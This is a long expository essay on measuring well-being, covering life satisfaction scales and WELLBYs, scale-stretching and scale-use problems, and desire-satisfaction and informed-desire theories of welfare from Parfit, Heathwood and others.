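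The second objection is that the theory implies nothing can be good or bad for a dog, because dogs have no view of their lives as a whole. Setting a dog on fire, for example, wouldn't reduce its well-being. A defender could say that well-being is pleasure for dogs and satisfaction for people, but would then have to explain why pleasure is good for a dog and not for a person.

A welfarist who uses the ratings only as evidence of welfare can accept both objections, though she still needs some other way to find out how well dogs and babies are doing.

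### The WELLBY

Economists who use these ratings to compare policies often count in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises 200 people's ratings by half a point for three years produces 200 × 0.5 × 3 = 300 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury includes the unit in its guidance on appraising public spending, so that officials can compare, say, a mental health service with a bus route. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, cite the Treasury's 2021 appraisal manual, the Green Book, as an example of how well-being scales now inform policy.

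Adding up WELLBYs treats a rise from 2 to 3 as equal to a rise from 7 to 8. It also treats a point on one person's scale as equal to a point on anyone else's. Many economists doubt both assumptions.

### Stretching the scale

Suppose two people in one group rate their lives at 3 and 8, and two people in another both answer 5. The first group has the higher mean rating. But the true levels of well-being behind answers of 3, 5 and 8 may be 3, 6 and 8, in which case the second group has the higher mean well-being.

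| | Answers | Mean | Relabelled answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 3 and 8 | 5.5 | 3 and 8 | 5.5 |
| Second group | 5 and 5 | 5 | 6 and 6 | 6 |

Now the second group is ahead, although everyone's answers are still in the same order. If the answers are only ordinal, an analyst has no reason to prefer one set of labels to the other.

Relabelling can't reverse every comparison. If the first group had answered 5 and 8, it would have stayed ahead however anyone stretched the scale. To check whether a reversal is possible, one can compare the share of each group that answers at or below each point on the scale. If one group never has the larger share, no relabelling can put it behind. In the original example, half of the first group and none of the second answer 3 or below, but half of the first group and all of the second answer 5 or below. Each group has the larger share at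 some point, so some relabelling reverses the means.

Bond and Lang (2019) also point out in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that many surveys offer only three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and that two people who both say "pretty happy" may not be equally happy. Researchers can rank two groups' average happiness without assuming anything about these hidden differences only if, among other things, nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest, which practically never happens in real surveys.

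Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, within each group. Let h be a person's happiness on that assumption, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in her group. Now replace every h with exp(ch), where c is some positive number. Everyone keeps the same place in the order, but the group's mean becomes

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

which also depends on how spread out the group is. If one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the first is ahead. With c = 1, the new means are exp(1.5) = 4.48 and exp(1.52) = 4.57, and the second is ahead. The new labels stretch the top of the scale, which favours the group with more people at the extremes. If the group that was ahead is also the more spread out, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. Only exactly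 equal spreads rule out a reversal of this kind.

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) tested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

Some findings are harder to reverse than others, though. The Easterlin paradox is the claim that people don't become happier on average as their country gets richer. In American data from 1973 to 2006, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, but the spread of happiness also fell. The relation between income and average happiness turns positive once the stretching of the bottom of the scale passes c = 0.68. It takes a much more drastic relabelling, with c at 2.25, for the positive relation to become statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

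Bond and Lang show that the order of people's answers isn't enough to rank most groups, but the answers may contain more than their order. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close the steps on the scale are to equal, rather than whether they are exactly equal, and researchers can test this.

### How even are the steps?

One test of people's ratings compares them with what those people do next. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. They looked at people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year, and at whether they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by the next.

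In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of social and economic variables that included income, education and marital status. Some margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other variables explained 8.9%. Still, it is impressive that one number that people make up did as well as all the other variables combined. The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction, and allowing for a curve improved the predictions very little.

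This is good evidence that people don't choose their numbers at random, but weaker evidence that the steps between the numbers are equal. A straight line between ratings and departures shows equal steps only if people's readiness to leave also rises evenly with their dissatisfaction. If it rises unevenly, unequal steps could offset that and still produce a straight line. This would be a coincidence, and it is less likely because the pattern looks similar across most of the areas of life, but the study can't rule it out. People were also rating their homes and jobs, which may be easier to judge than a whole life.

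In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur had 1,127 British and American adults rate their life satisfaction and then move sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. They scored each person's spacing from 0 to 1 by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means equal gaps, and a score of 1 means that a single gap takes up the whole scale.

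The average score was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed checks on attention and understanding. This figure is adjusted for low effort and for the roughly 36% who said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods mostly gave similar or lower scores. For example, when people rated their own height from 0 to 10, comparing their ratings with their actual heights gave a score of about 0.14.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures from equal steps small. That may understate them a little, since sliders set at random would score about 0.3 on average. Relabelling 3, 5 and 8 as 3, 6 and 8 scores only about 0.1 if the stretching and shrinking are spread evenly over the steps involved. So the reversal in the example needs less distortion than the average respondent reports.

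They then re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers on well-being, producing more than 28,000 estimates. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of these estimates, but only about 25% if the relabelling had to be as mild as the average respondent's. Hardly any of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed by such mild relabelling. Bond and Lang's worry about differences hidden within each answer also seems minor, because a continuous life satisfaction scale gave nearly the same results as the usual one.

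So if a careful study finds that unemployment lowers life satisfaction, unequal steps on the scale are unlikely to account for the finding. But Kaiser and Lepinteur found that relative sizes, such as the effect of unemployment compared with that of income, can change substantially even under mild relabelling. This is a bigger problem for the WELLBY, because officials use it to compare the sizes of effects. Imagine that one programme raises 100 people from 2 to 3 for a year and another, at the same cost, raises 110 people from 7 to 8. The first produces 100 WELLBYs and the second 110. But if the step from 2 to 3 is a fifth larger than the step from 7 to 8, the first programme does as much good as raising 120 people from 7 to 8, and an official who relied on WELLBYs and could fund only one programme would choose the wrong one.

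### One person's 7 and another's

Even if the steps between ratings were equal for everyone, two people could use the same scale differently. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups turn their happiness into answers in the same way, assuming that happiness can be put on a scale where it is normally distributed. In every case where the data allowed a test, they rejected the hypothesis that the groups do this in the same way.

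Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to measure differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people rate the same thing differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind among about 3,350 online workers, and these were correlated with demographic characteristics. Purely random differences would mostly average out in large groups, but a larger survey won't remove the bias if older people tend to give higher numbers than younger people for the same thing.

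Their correction uses a "shifter", which represents where a person centres her scale, and a "stretcher", which represents how widely she spreads her answers. Suppose three people's true satisfaction, s, rises from 5 to 6.

| How the person answers | Before | After | WELLBYs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| s + 1 (shifted) | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2s − 5 (stretched) | 5 | 7 | 2 |

A shift makes the second person look better off than the first, but it cancels out when the analyst looks at changes in ratings. A stretch distorts the changes too, so a policy that benefits people with stretched scales will look better than one that benefits others equally. The correction assumes that people rate their own lives much as they answer the calibration questions, and it leaves open the philosophical question of what makes two people's levels of well-being equal.

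The December 2023 revision of the paper is still an interim version. Kaiser called the work a "major methodological innovation" in The Unjournal's public evaluation, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). The Unjournal plans another evaluation once the team releases a revised paper with data from the Understanding America Study.

### Do people choose what they think will satisfy them?

Economists who treat ratings as a substitute for preferences usually assume that people choose whatever they expect will satisfy them most. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this on 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. The surveys drew on 13 imaginary choices. One was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep and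 a job that paid $140,000 but meant unusual hours and only 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they disagreed, they tended to differ in one direction, as these results from the students show. The percentages exclude students who expected to be equally happy either way.

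| Choice | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 3% | 22% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

The choice between an apple and an orange served as a check on the method. Little apart from enjoyment depends on which fruit someone eats, so the answers should have agreed, and they nearly always did. They disagreed more often about careers and colleges, where a welfarist would most like to rely on them.

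Asking each person both questions may have exaggerated the mismatch. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap was 7.4 percentage points instead of 10.8. The choices were also hypothetical. But only 7% of students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one.

Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of the students' choices. On its own it explained 38% of the variation, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised this only to 41%. The aspects that added most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. In Denver, answers to the life satisfaction question failed to match people's choices in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness.

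A welfarist can't use ratings as a simple substitute for preferences, at least for important decisions. For policy, this matters most when money is involved. In all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Suppose a quieter street raises someone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points and an extra £1,000 a year raises it by 0.1. Judging by her ratings, the quiet is worth £2,000 a year to her. But if money counts for twice as much in her choices as in her ratings, she would pay only £1,000. Benjamin and colleagues warn that valuations based on ratings may therefore exceed what people would really pay, unless other gaps between surveys and real life cancel the difference.

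It isn't obvious which figure an official should use. Some psychologists think that people who choose the money are making a mistake, because they give too much weight to things they can easily count. If so, the ratings are the better guide. But if people choose a practical career because they want purpose or control in their own lives, the ratings leave out something that matters to them. The importance of family happiness is a problem for relying on choices instead, because a student who gives up her passion partly for her parents' sake may get exactly what she prefers without being any better off herself.

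## Is a person better off whenever she gets what she prefers?

Many economists would say that the student who gives up her passion for her parents' sake is better off. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) quotes the economist D. M. Winch, who wrote in 1971 that a person counts as better off "if he is in a chosen position". The student chose the practical career, so by Winch's definition she is better off, whatever her reasons.

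Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), describes how economists came to think this way. A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he also wanted to express it in money and saw that he could do so only indirectly, through people's desires and aversions. Later economists stopped defining welfare as states of consciousness and defined it in terms of desires instead. By 1977 John Harsanyi was defending what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is her own wants and preferences.

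Preferences appealed to economists because economists could observe people's choices and didn't have to tell anyone what was good for them. They can have one advantage without the other. An economist could ask people what they want and respect their answers, or study their choices and still doubt that they choose well.

A revealed preference is a preference that an economist attributes to someone on the evidence of her choices. If Ana takes the promotion when she could have kept her old job, she reveals a preference for the promotion. As long as her choices are consistent, the economist can give each option a number so that

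u(x) > u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y

The rule that assigns these numbers is an ordinal utility function. "Utility" here no longer means pleasure, as it did for Bentham. Only the order of the numbers matters. Showing how much more Ana wants one job than another requires a cardinal function, which needs further evidence. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no utility function can represent those preferences, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself.

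Officials need amounts as well as rankings, so they often use willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. Suppose Ana would pay up to £600 a year for a quieter street and her neighbour would pay up to £300. In a cost-benefit analysis, the quiet is then worth £900 a year, and a scheme that costs £800 passes. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that choosing schemes this way promotes welfare only if what people would pay indicates what they prefer and getting what they prefer makes them better off.

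### The simple desire theory

According to the simplest desire theory, a person is better off whenever something she wants to be true is or becomes true, and worse off whenever it doesn't. Stronger desires count for more. She doesn't have to know that her desire was fulfilled or feel satisfied. If she wants her friends not to mock her behind her back but they do, her life goes worse even if she never finds out.

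On this view, the would-be novelist loses something on Nozick's experience machine, because she never writes a novel.

The main argument for desire theory is that a person's good can't be something she is indifferent to. Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that his good might fail to engage him in any way. Desire theorists can also explain why friendship and knowledge look like objective goods, since nearly everyone wants them. If someone has no interest in friendship, it is at least as plausible that friends would do her no good as that they would.

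But when people think about their own interests, they often seem to want things because those things are good for them. If Ana wants the promotion because she thinks it would be good for her, it is odd to say that the promotion is good for her because she wants it. A desire theorist can reply that Ana's reasons end in something she just wants, such as respect. But it still seems sensible for Ana to ask whether respect is worth wanting.

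Most desire theorists also restrict the theory to intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake, because satisfying other desires doesn't always benefit a person. Suppose a skier wants snow only because she has a trip planned. If it snows after she has had to cancel, the snow does her no good. Heathwood doubts that this restriction is quite right. A father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to. An economist who looks only at choices can't apply the restriction anyway, because people pay for means and for ends in the same way.

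### Desires that rest on mistakes

Suppose a man badly wants cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so the simple preference theory implies that eating it benefits him. The usual response is to count what he would want if he knew the facts, though this has problems too.

Heathwood thinks the simple theory can handle the case without this repair. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man, as the theory implies, but it is bad for him overall because it frustrates so many of his later desires. One can write his welfare as a sum:

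W = (strengths of the desires he satisfies) − (strengths of the desires he frustrates)

If his desire for the pie has a strength of 6, his desire not to be ill 10, and his desire to go hiking tomorrow 4, then eating the pie gives him 6 − (10 + 4) = −8, and leaving it gives him (10 + 4) − 6 = 8.

Likewise, Ana's promotion satisfies her ambition, but it may frustrate smaller desires every day for years. If it does, it is bad for her by the standard of her own desires. An economist can't learn this from her choice, which shows only that she wants the job now. To judge whether the promotion is good for her overall, someone has to predict what she will want later.

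### The stranger on the train

Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If a person is better off whenever she gets what she prefers, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible.

One repair is to count only desires about the person's own life. Mark Overvold proposed that a desire matters to someone's welfare only if what she wants could not happen at a time when she didn't exist. The stranger could recover even if Parfit didn't exist, so the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit. Overvold's rule also excludes anything that happens after a person's death. But it excludes too much. A football team can win whether or not a particular fan exists, so the rule implies that a victory does nothing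 for her. That is hard to believe if she wants her team to win as much as she wants anything in her own life.

Another repair is to count a satisfied preference only if the person knows it is satisfied. The fan then benefits when she sees her team win, and Parfit would benefit if he heard about the stranger. But on this view, a woman whose husband is secretly unfaithful is no worse off as long as she doesn't find out, and many people think she is worse off.

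The awareness requirement also brings desire theory very close to hedonism. Heathwood (2006) argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, so the most plausible versions of desire theory and hedonism are the same theory. This is a serious problem for anyone who became a desire theorist because of the experience machine, because the novelist in the tank believes that she is getting what she wants.

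A few philosophers accept that Parfit is better off when the stranger recovers. This lets them keep the simple theory, but an official could not then learn how well off Parfit is from any survey or record of choices, because Parfit's welfare depends partly on a recovery he doesn't know about.

### Self-sacrifice

Overvold also argued that desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible. A person who sacrifices herself acts voluntarily, knows what she is doing and goes against her own interest. But if she acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do. If she also knows the facts, a desire theorist seems committed to saying that the act is in her interest and so is not a sacrifice.

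Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime solves part of the problem. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto yourself. You get the outcome you most prefer, but you lose all the desires you would have satisfied in the rest of your life. Your total is far lower than it would have been, so the act counts as a sacrifice.

Heathwood gives a smaller case that this doesn't solve. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so that your friend will take it. Your craving lasts all evening, but you never regret your choice. If your desire for your friend to have the slice has a strength of 7 and your own craving has a strength of 6, giving the slice away scores 7 − 6 = 1 and eating it scores 6 − 7 = −1, so the sum implies that you were better off giving it away.

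Henry Sidgwick avoided such results by considering only what a person desires for himself, not what he wants benevolently for others. But devoted parents seem to benefit when their children flourish, and the student may benefit in the same way from her parents' happiness. That seems to depend on how she wants them to be happy. Their happiness is probably good for her if she longs to see it, but it may not be if she only feels that she owes it to them.

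### The addict

Parfit raises another problem for measuring well-being by adding up fulfilled desires. Suppose he offers to inject you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and to give you all the doses you need. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now. If the morning desire has a strength of 8, fulfilling it adds 8 × 365 = 2,920 units a year. If you also wish every day, with a strength of 5, that you weren't addicted, that subtracts 1,825 units. You would still be 1,095 units ahead, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer.

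Parfit concluded that a desire theorist should use people's global desires and rank whole lives. If you would rather live without an addictive drug, that life is better for you, however many morning cravings the other life satisfies. But some people never form a view of their lives as a whole, and animals can't. Dogs raise the same difficulty for life satisfaction theories. A desire theorist could instead count only the desires a person wants to have, but then people who never reflect on their desires would be no better off when they satisfied them.

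Ranking whole lives also brings back the problem raised by the trolley case. You preferred the life that ended on the track, so this test counts it as the best life for you. Heathwood compares the trolley and addict cases to Scylla and Charybdis, since a theorist who avoids one runs into the other. Adding up desires explains why your sacrifice left you worse off, but it also implies that the addict is better off. Ranking lives avoids that result about the addict but can't explain why your sacrifice was bad for you.

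### When does the benefit come?

Adding up desires raises a further problem, because desires change. Suppose a woman wants for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday, but by the time the day arrives she dreads it. It seems better for her to stay on the ground, however long and strongly she wanted to jump. R. M. Hare would count only her desires about the time at which she has them. But if she would regret for years afterwards that she hadn't jumped, perhaps she should force herself.

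Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, asks when a person benefits if she desires something at one time and it comes about at another. In the first of his two cases, Helen sang karaoke as a student and didn't care how well she sang. At 50 she takes singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. She did, although she doesn't know it. In the second, Gary, at 21, wants to live in Japan one day. He loses all interest by his late twenties, and when he is 30 his company sends him there for two years.

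| When a person benefits | Helen | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| When she has the desire | At fifty | At 21 |
| When the thing she wants happens | As a student | At thirty |
| At whichever of these times is later | At fifty | At thirty |
| At both times taken together, but at neither alone | Both periods as a unit | Both periods as a unit |
| Only when the two times coincide | Never | Never |
| When she has the desire, unless its object comes only after she has lost it (Choo's view) | At fifty | Never |

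Choo defends his answer with two principles. The first is that nobody benefits from something at a time when she doesn't want it, since she would be indifferent to it then. This rules out a benefit to Gary at 30. The second is that nobody benefits before everything the benefit depends on has happened, which rules out a benefit to Gary at 21. Helen's case satisfies both principles when she is 50.

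The view that a person benefits only when the two times coincide satisfies them too. Choo rejects it because he thinks Helen does benefit. He also argues that distance in time shouldn't matter if distance in space doesn't, and desire theorists already accept that a person can benefit from events far away.

In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner takes the opposite view of Gary and argues that satisfying a person's past desire now raises her welfare in the past. If Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be, it is already true in 2025 that she will get what she wants. Choo replies that it was also true in 1999 that Eve would have this desire and that it would be fulfilled. If such truths about the future were enough for her to benefit, Choo argues, she would have been benefiting since 1999, which is absurd.

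Choo's view is more convincing about Gary than about Helen. Choo admits that not everyone shares his intuitions about both cases, and Helen never learns that she sang well, much as the person in Parfit's example never learns that the stranger recovered. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester argues that a person benefits from getting what she wants only if she wants it while it is the case and is aware of it, so on his view Helen gains nothing.

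If Choo or Forrester is right about Gary, purchases are a poor measure of welfare, because people usually choose things before they get them. A woman who pays in January for a skydive in June shows how much she wants it in January, but satisfying that desire does not benefit her if it is gone by June.

Her payment also reflects the strength of her desire at a single moment. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell considers a driver who has a sudden, powerful urge to shout at another motorist and a moderate desire, which he has had for years, to finish writing a book. If all that matters is how strong a desire is when it is fulfilled, shouting benefits him more than finishing the book. Mariqueo-Russell would count a desire's average strength and how long the person has had it. This gives a more sensible answer, but it requires a history of the driver's desires,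 which a single choice doesn't provide.

### Wanting something and being disposed to choose it

Heathwood thinks that several of these problems arise because "want" has two meanings. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who is about to go for a walk in the country when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance asking for company. With a sinking heart, he visits the acquaintance instead. He acted freely, so in one sense he must have wanted to visit more than to walk, but in another sense he didn't want to visit at all.

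Heathwood distinguishes two kinds of wanting. Behavioural desire is a disposition to act in ways that the person believes will bring something about. Genuine attraction is finding something appealing and being at least somewhat enthusiastic about it. He proposes that only genuine attraction matters to welfare.

This gives a good answer in the pizza case. You were disposed to give the slice away, but only eating it appealed to you, so you made a real sacrifice. If you had been delighted to see your friend enjoy it, giving it away might have been best for you too. Heathwood can therefore distinguish the student who longs to see her parents happy from the one who acts out of duty, without excluding every desire about other people.

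Whether Parfit's addict benefits from the drug depends on whether it appeals to him, which Parfit doesn't say. If he takes it each morning without enthusiasm, he is like the man in Warren Quinn's example who turns on every radio he sees for no reason, and he gains nothing. If the drug appeals to him and has no bad effects, Heathwood says that it benefits him, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Heathwood compares the case to introducing someone to a new food or hobby. Many people will still find this hard to believe, but ordinary addictions ruin people's health and work, which is difficult to set aside when judging Parfit's case.

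Heathwood also discusses Lois, a museum visitor who overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. The remark gives her a desire not to be eaten by one. She would pay more for this than for almost anything else she wants that day, so on a theory that measures desires by hypothetical choices, fulfilling the new desire benefits her tremendously. But she knows there is no danger and can't feel strongly about it, so on Heathwood's view she gains nothing.

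Heathwood holds that winning a game of chess does no good to a being that has goals but no enthusiasm. One might object that his proposal leaves such beings out. He compares them to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and suggests that people who disagree are imagining someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things.

A more ordinary difficulty concerns things people already have. Mariqueo-Russell points out that the desire to stay employed is usually dormant until something threatens the job. If welfare depends on enthusiasm, a secure job seems to do little for someone who takes it for granted. Heathwood could reply, as he does about Lois, that losing the job would arouse strong desires and frustrate many others. This explains why the loss would be bad for her, but on this view the security itself still counts for less than most people think it does.

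Heathwood's proposal creates a problem for anyone who measures welfare by choice. Choices reveal what people are disposed to do, which he accepts can "float free" of what attracts them. He adds that making welfare easier to measure doesn't make a theory more likely to be true. That is a fair defense of his standard of welfare, but a decision procedure still needs evidence of what attracts people, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them how much things appeal to them. Economists who studied choices to avoid doubts about rating scales would then face those doubts again.

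Choices may also fail to show whether someone is gaining something good or escaping something bad. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, describes two violinists who both prefer that the guests at a party listen to them. The newcomer expects nobody to listen and would be thrilled if they did. The diva expects everyone to listen and hates the idea of being ignored. Being heard is very good for the newcomer, and being ignored makes little difference to her. The diva is barely affected by being heard, but being ignored is very bad for her. Both might pay £50 for the guests' attention. An official who gives priority to people who are badly off needs to know which violinist would be badly off without that attention, and she can't learn this from what they would pay.

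Pallies attributes the difference to what each violinist is disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in. He still isn't a hedonist, because he thinks the audience's attention is itself good for the newcomer, even if she is too absorbed in playing to notice it.

### Do feelings do the work?

In *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* (*Analysis*, April 2026), Fanciullo argues against two claims that some desire theorists now make: that getting what one wants is the only thing good in itself for a person, and that getting what one is averse to is the only thing bad in itself. He thinks desire and aversion affect welfare through the feelings they produce.

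He starts with a day spent staring at a wall without any emotion. A day of nothing but joy at getting what one wants, or relief at escaping what one dreads, would be better, and a day of disappointment or anxiety would be worse. These feelings depend on what a person believes. A traveller who reaches the airport on time feels relieved even if, unknown to her, her plane has already left.

Fanciullo attacks a theory on which disappointment can be bad for someone only if she is averse to it. A disappointed person is aware of her disappointment, so on this theory she believes that something she is averse to is happening. According to Fanciullo, that belief produces anxiety. The anxiety is also bad for her, so she must be averse to it, which produces more anxiety, and so on without end. But people who learn that they won't get the pizza they wanted normally feel disappointed without this endless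 anxiety.

The argument depends on the claim that people feel anxious whenever they believe they are getting something they are averse to. This is plausible for missed flights, but less so for a feeling someone already has. If disappointed people don't feel anxious about their disappointment, the reason may be that an aversion to one's own feelings doesn't cause anxiety. Fanciullo treats the missing anxiety as evidence against the desire theory, but it could equally be evidence against his claim about when people feel anxious.

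Fanciullo also allows that desire theorists could say that feeling disappointed is just seeing one's desire as frustrated, so they need no further aversion to explain why disappointment is bad. But then welfare depends on whether people think they are getting what they want, and the novelist on the experience machine again counts as doing well. Fanciullo says his argument gives hedonism only limited support, since it doesn't show that only feelings matter.

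### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson think economists can keep using preferences to measure welfare without accepting a desire theory of it. They agree that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people's preferences aren't always self-interested and often rest on false beliefs. But preferences can still be evidence of welfare, much as a good appetite can be evidence of health.

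Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions under which Hausman would treat choices as evidence:

- People have true beliefs about their options.
- They are competent judges of what is good for them.
- They are choosing with their own well-being in mind.

A woman who drinks arsenic because she thinks it is water is mistaken about her options. A hungry man who gives his sandwich to a starving stranger isn't choosing for his own sake. An economist who accepts Hausman's account can ignore both choices when measuring well-being, and she doesn't need to decide whether the stranger's meal also benefits the man who gave it away.

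Competence is harder to establish because, as Hausman admits, one needs some idea of what welfare is to tell whether people judge their own welfare well. He answers that platitudes are enough. Everyone agrees, whatever their theory of well-being, that enjoyment contributes to it and illness diminishes it. If people's choices in some area of life fit such platitudes, economists can trust those choices.

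Hersch replies that where a platitude applies, officials hardly need to study people's choices. They need help with questions such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether the state should require people to have health insurance. No platitude covers these questions, so an economist must assume that people judge them just as well as they judge the easier cases. Hersch is willing to grant this assumption, but his main objection is that platitudes support other measures equally well.

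It is also a platitude that people are usually competent judges of how their own lives are going, which supports using life satisfaction surveys. Hersch accepts that the measures mostly favour the same policies. But if Easterlin is right that economic growth does little for average happiness, a government that relies on income will give growth a much higher priority than one that relies on surveys. Ranking colonoscopies by patients' preferences also gives a different result from ranking them by total pain. Platitudes don't settle which measure to follow in such cases. A theory of welfare might, but Hausman wanted to do without one.

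An economist also cannot settle the matter by checking how reliable choices are. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's choices usually matched their predictions of their own happiness. But to use the mismatches to calculate how often choices are wrong, an economist would first have to decide whether choices or predictions are closer to welfare.

Hausman and McPherson therefore still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough for policy, or at least that they are the best evidence available. Hersch concludes that officials must commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure for practical reasons such as convenience, or stop trying to promote well-being. This conclusion is a little too pessimistic, because the evidential account can still help economists reject bad evidence. An economist can discover that people have false beliefs about their options without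 any theory of welfare, and she can often find out whose benefit they are acting for by asking them.

This discredits Ana's choice, because she doesn't know what the new job is like, but it doesn't show that the promotion would be bad for her. Although she would decline it if she knew more, the economist still needs a reason to trust the better-informed Ana's preferences over those of the Ana who will have to do the job.

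## Would the preferences of a fully informed person do better?

People usually trust what they want after learning the facts more than what they wanted before. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass when he learns that it contains poison. Another person wants to see a man hanged, but changes his mind when he learns that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better, and the new information seems to have made it so. The same reasoning favours the better-informed Ana, who would decline the promotion.

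Informed-desire theorists hold that what is good for a person is what she would want, or want for herself, if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.

The informed-desire theory also covers people who haven't made a mistake. In a case known as the orphan monk, a boy grows up in a monastery, cut off from the outside world. As a young man he may stay, or leave and work as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those lives are like, so he stays. His choice doesn't rest on a false belief, yet he might be much better off as a gardener. Parfit's proposal to rank whole lives by a person's global desires can't explain this, because the only life the monk wants is the one he knows. An informed-desire theorist can say that he would choose gardening if he knew what it was like.

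### From Sidgwick to Railton

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the idea to Mill's competent judges. Mill used them to rank pleasures, but the same test can apply to anything. If someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her.

Sidgwick gave the theory its modern form. He considered identifying a person's good with what that person would desire given a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get it. The monk would therefore need to know both a gardener's hours and wages and how it feels to work outdoors all day and go home to a family. Heathwood points out that Sidgwick didn't accept this view in the end.

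Later writers added conditions on how the person thinks. On the test that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* takes from Richard Brandt's work of 1979, a desire is informed if someone has it when she is aware of all the relevant facts and makes no logical error. In 1982 Harsanyi asked for more. The wants that matter are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. (He also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy.)

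Under Harsanyi's test, a person's own wants still determine their welfare, but these are the wants they would have if they reasoned with the greatest possible care, and nobody has ever reasoned that way about everything. An economist who adopts the test can therefore no longer infer people's welfare from their choices.

In 1986, Peter Railton instead identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. On this account, the informed person advises the ordinary one rather than choosing for himself.

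### Choosing for oneself and giving advice

One can state the two versions as formulas, where S is any person and x is anything she might get:

Informed self: x is good for S if S would want x for herself, were she fully informed.

Advisor: x is good for S if S, were she fully informed, would want her actual, uninformed self to get x.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author use a trip to the cinema to show why the informed-self formula fails. A woman who wants to see a film would do well to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and so has no wish to look it up. The informed-self formula implies that looking it up does the woman no good. The advisor formula implies that it does her good, since her informed self would want her uninformed self to check.

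James Griffin's caviar example, which Heathwood discusses, is a problem for the informed-self formula even if the theory is only about what is good in itself. A defender could use that restriction to set aside the example of checking the time, which is only a means. But Griffin's fully informed self might want caviar for its own sake, since with enough training of his palate he might come to love it. Griffin doesn't like caviar now, so giving it to him wouldn't benefit him. His advisor can take his present tastes into account and recommend something else.

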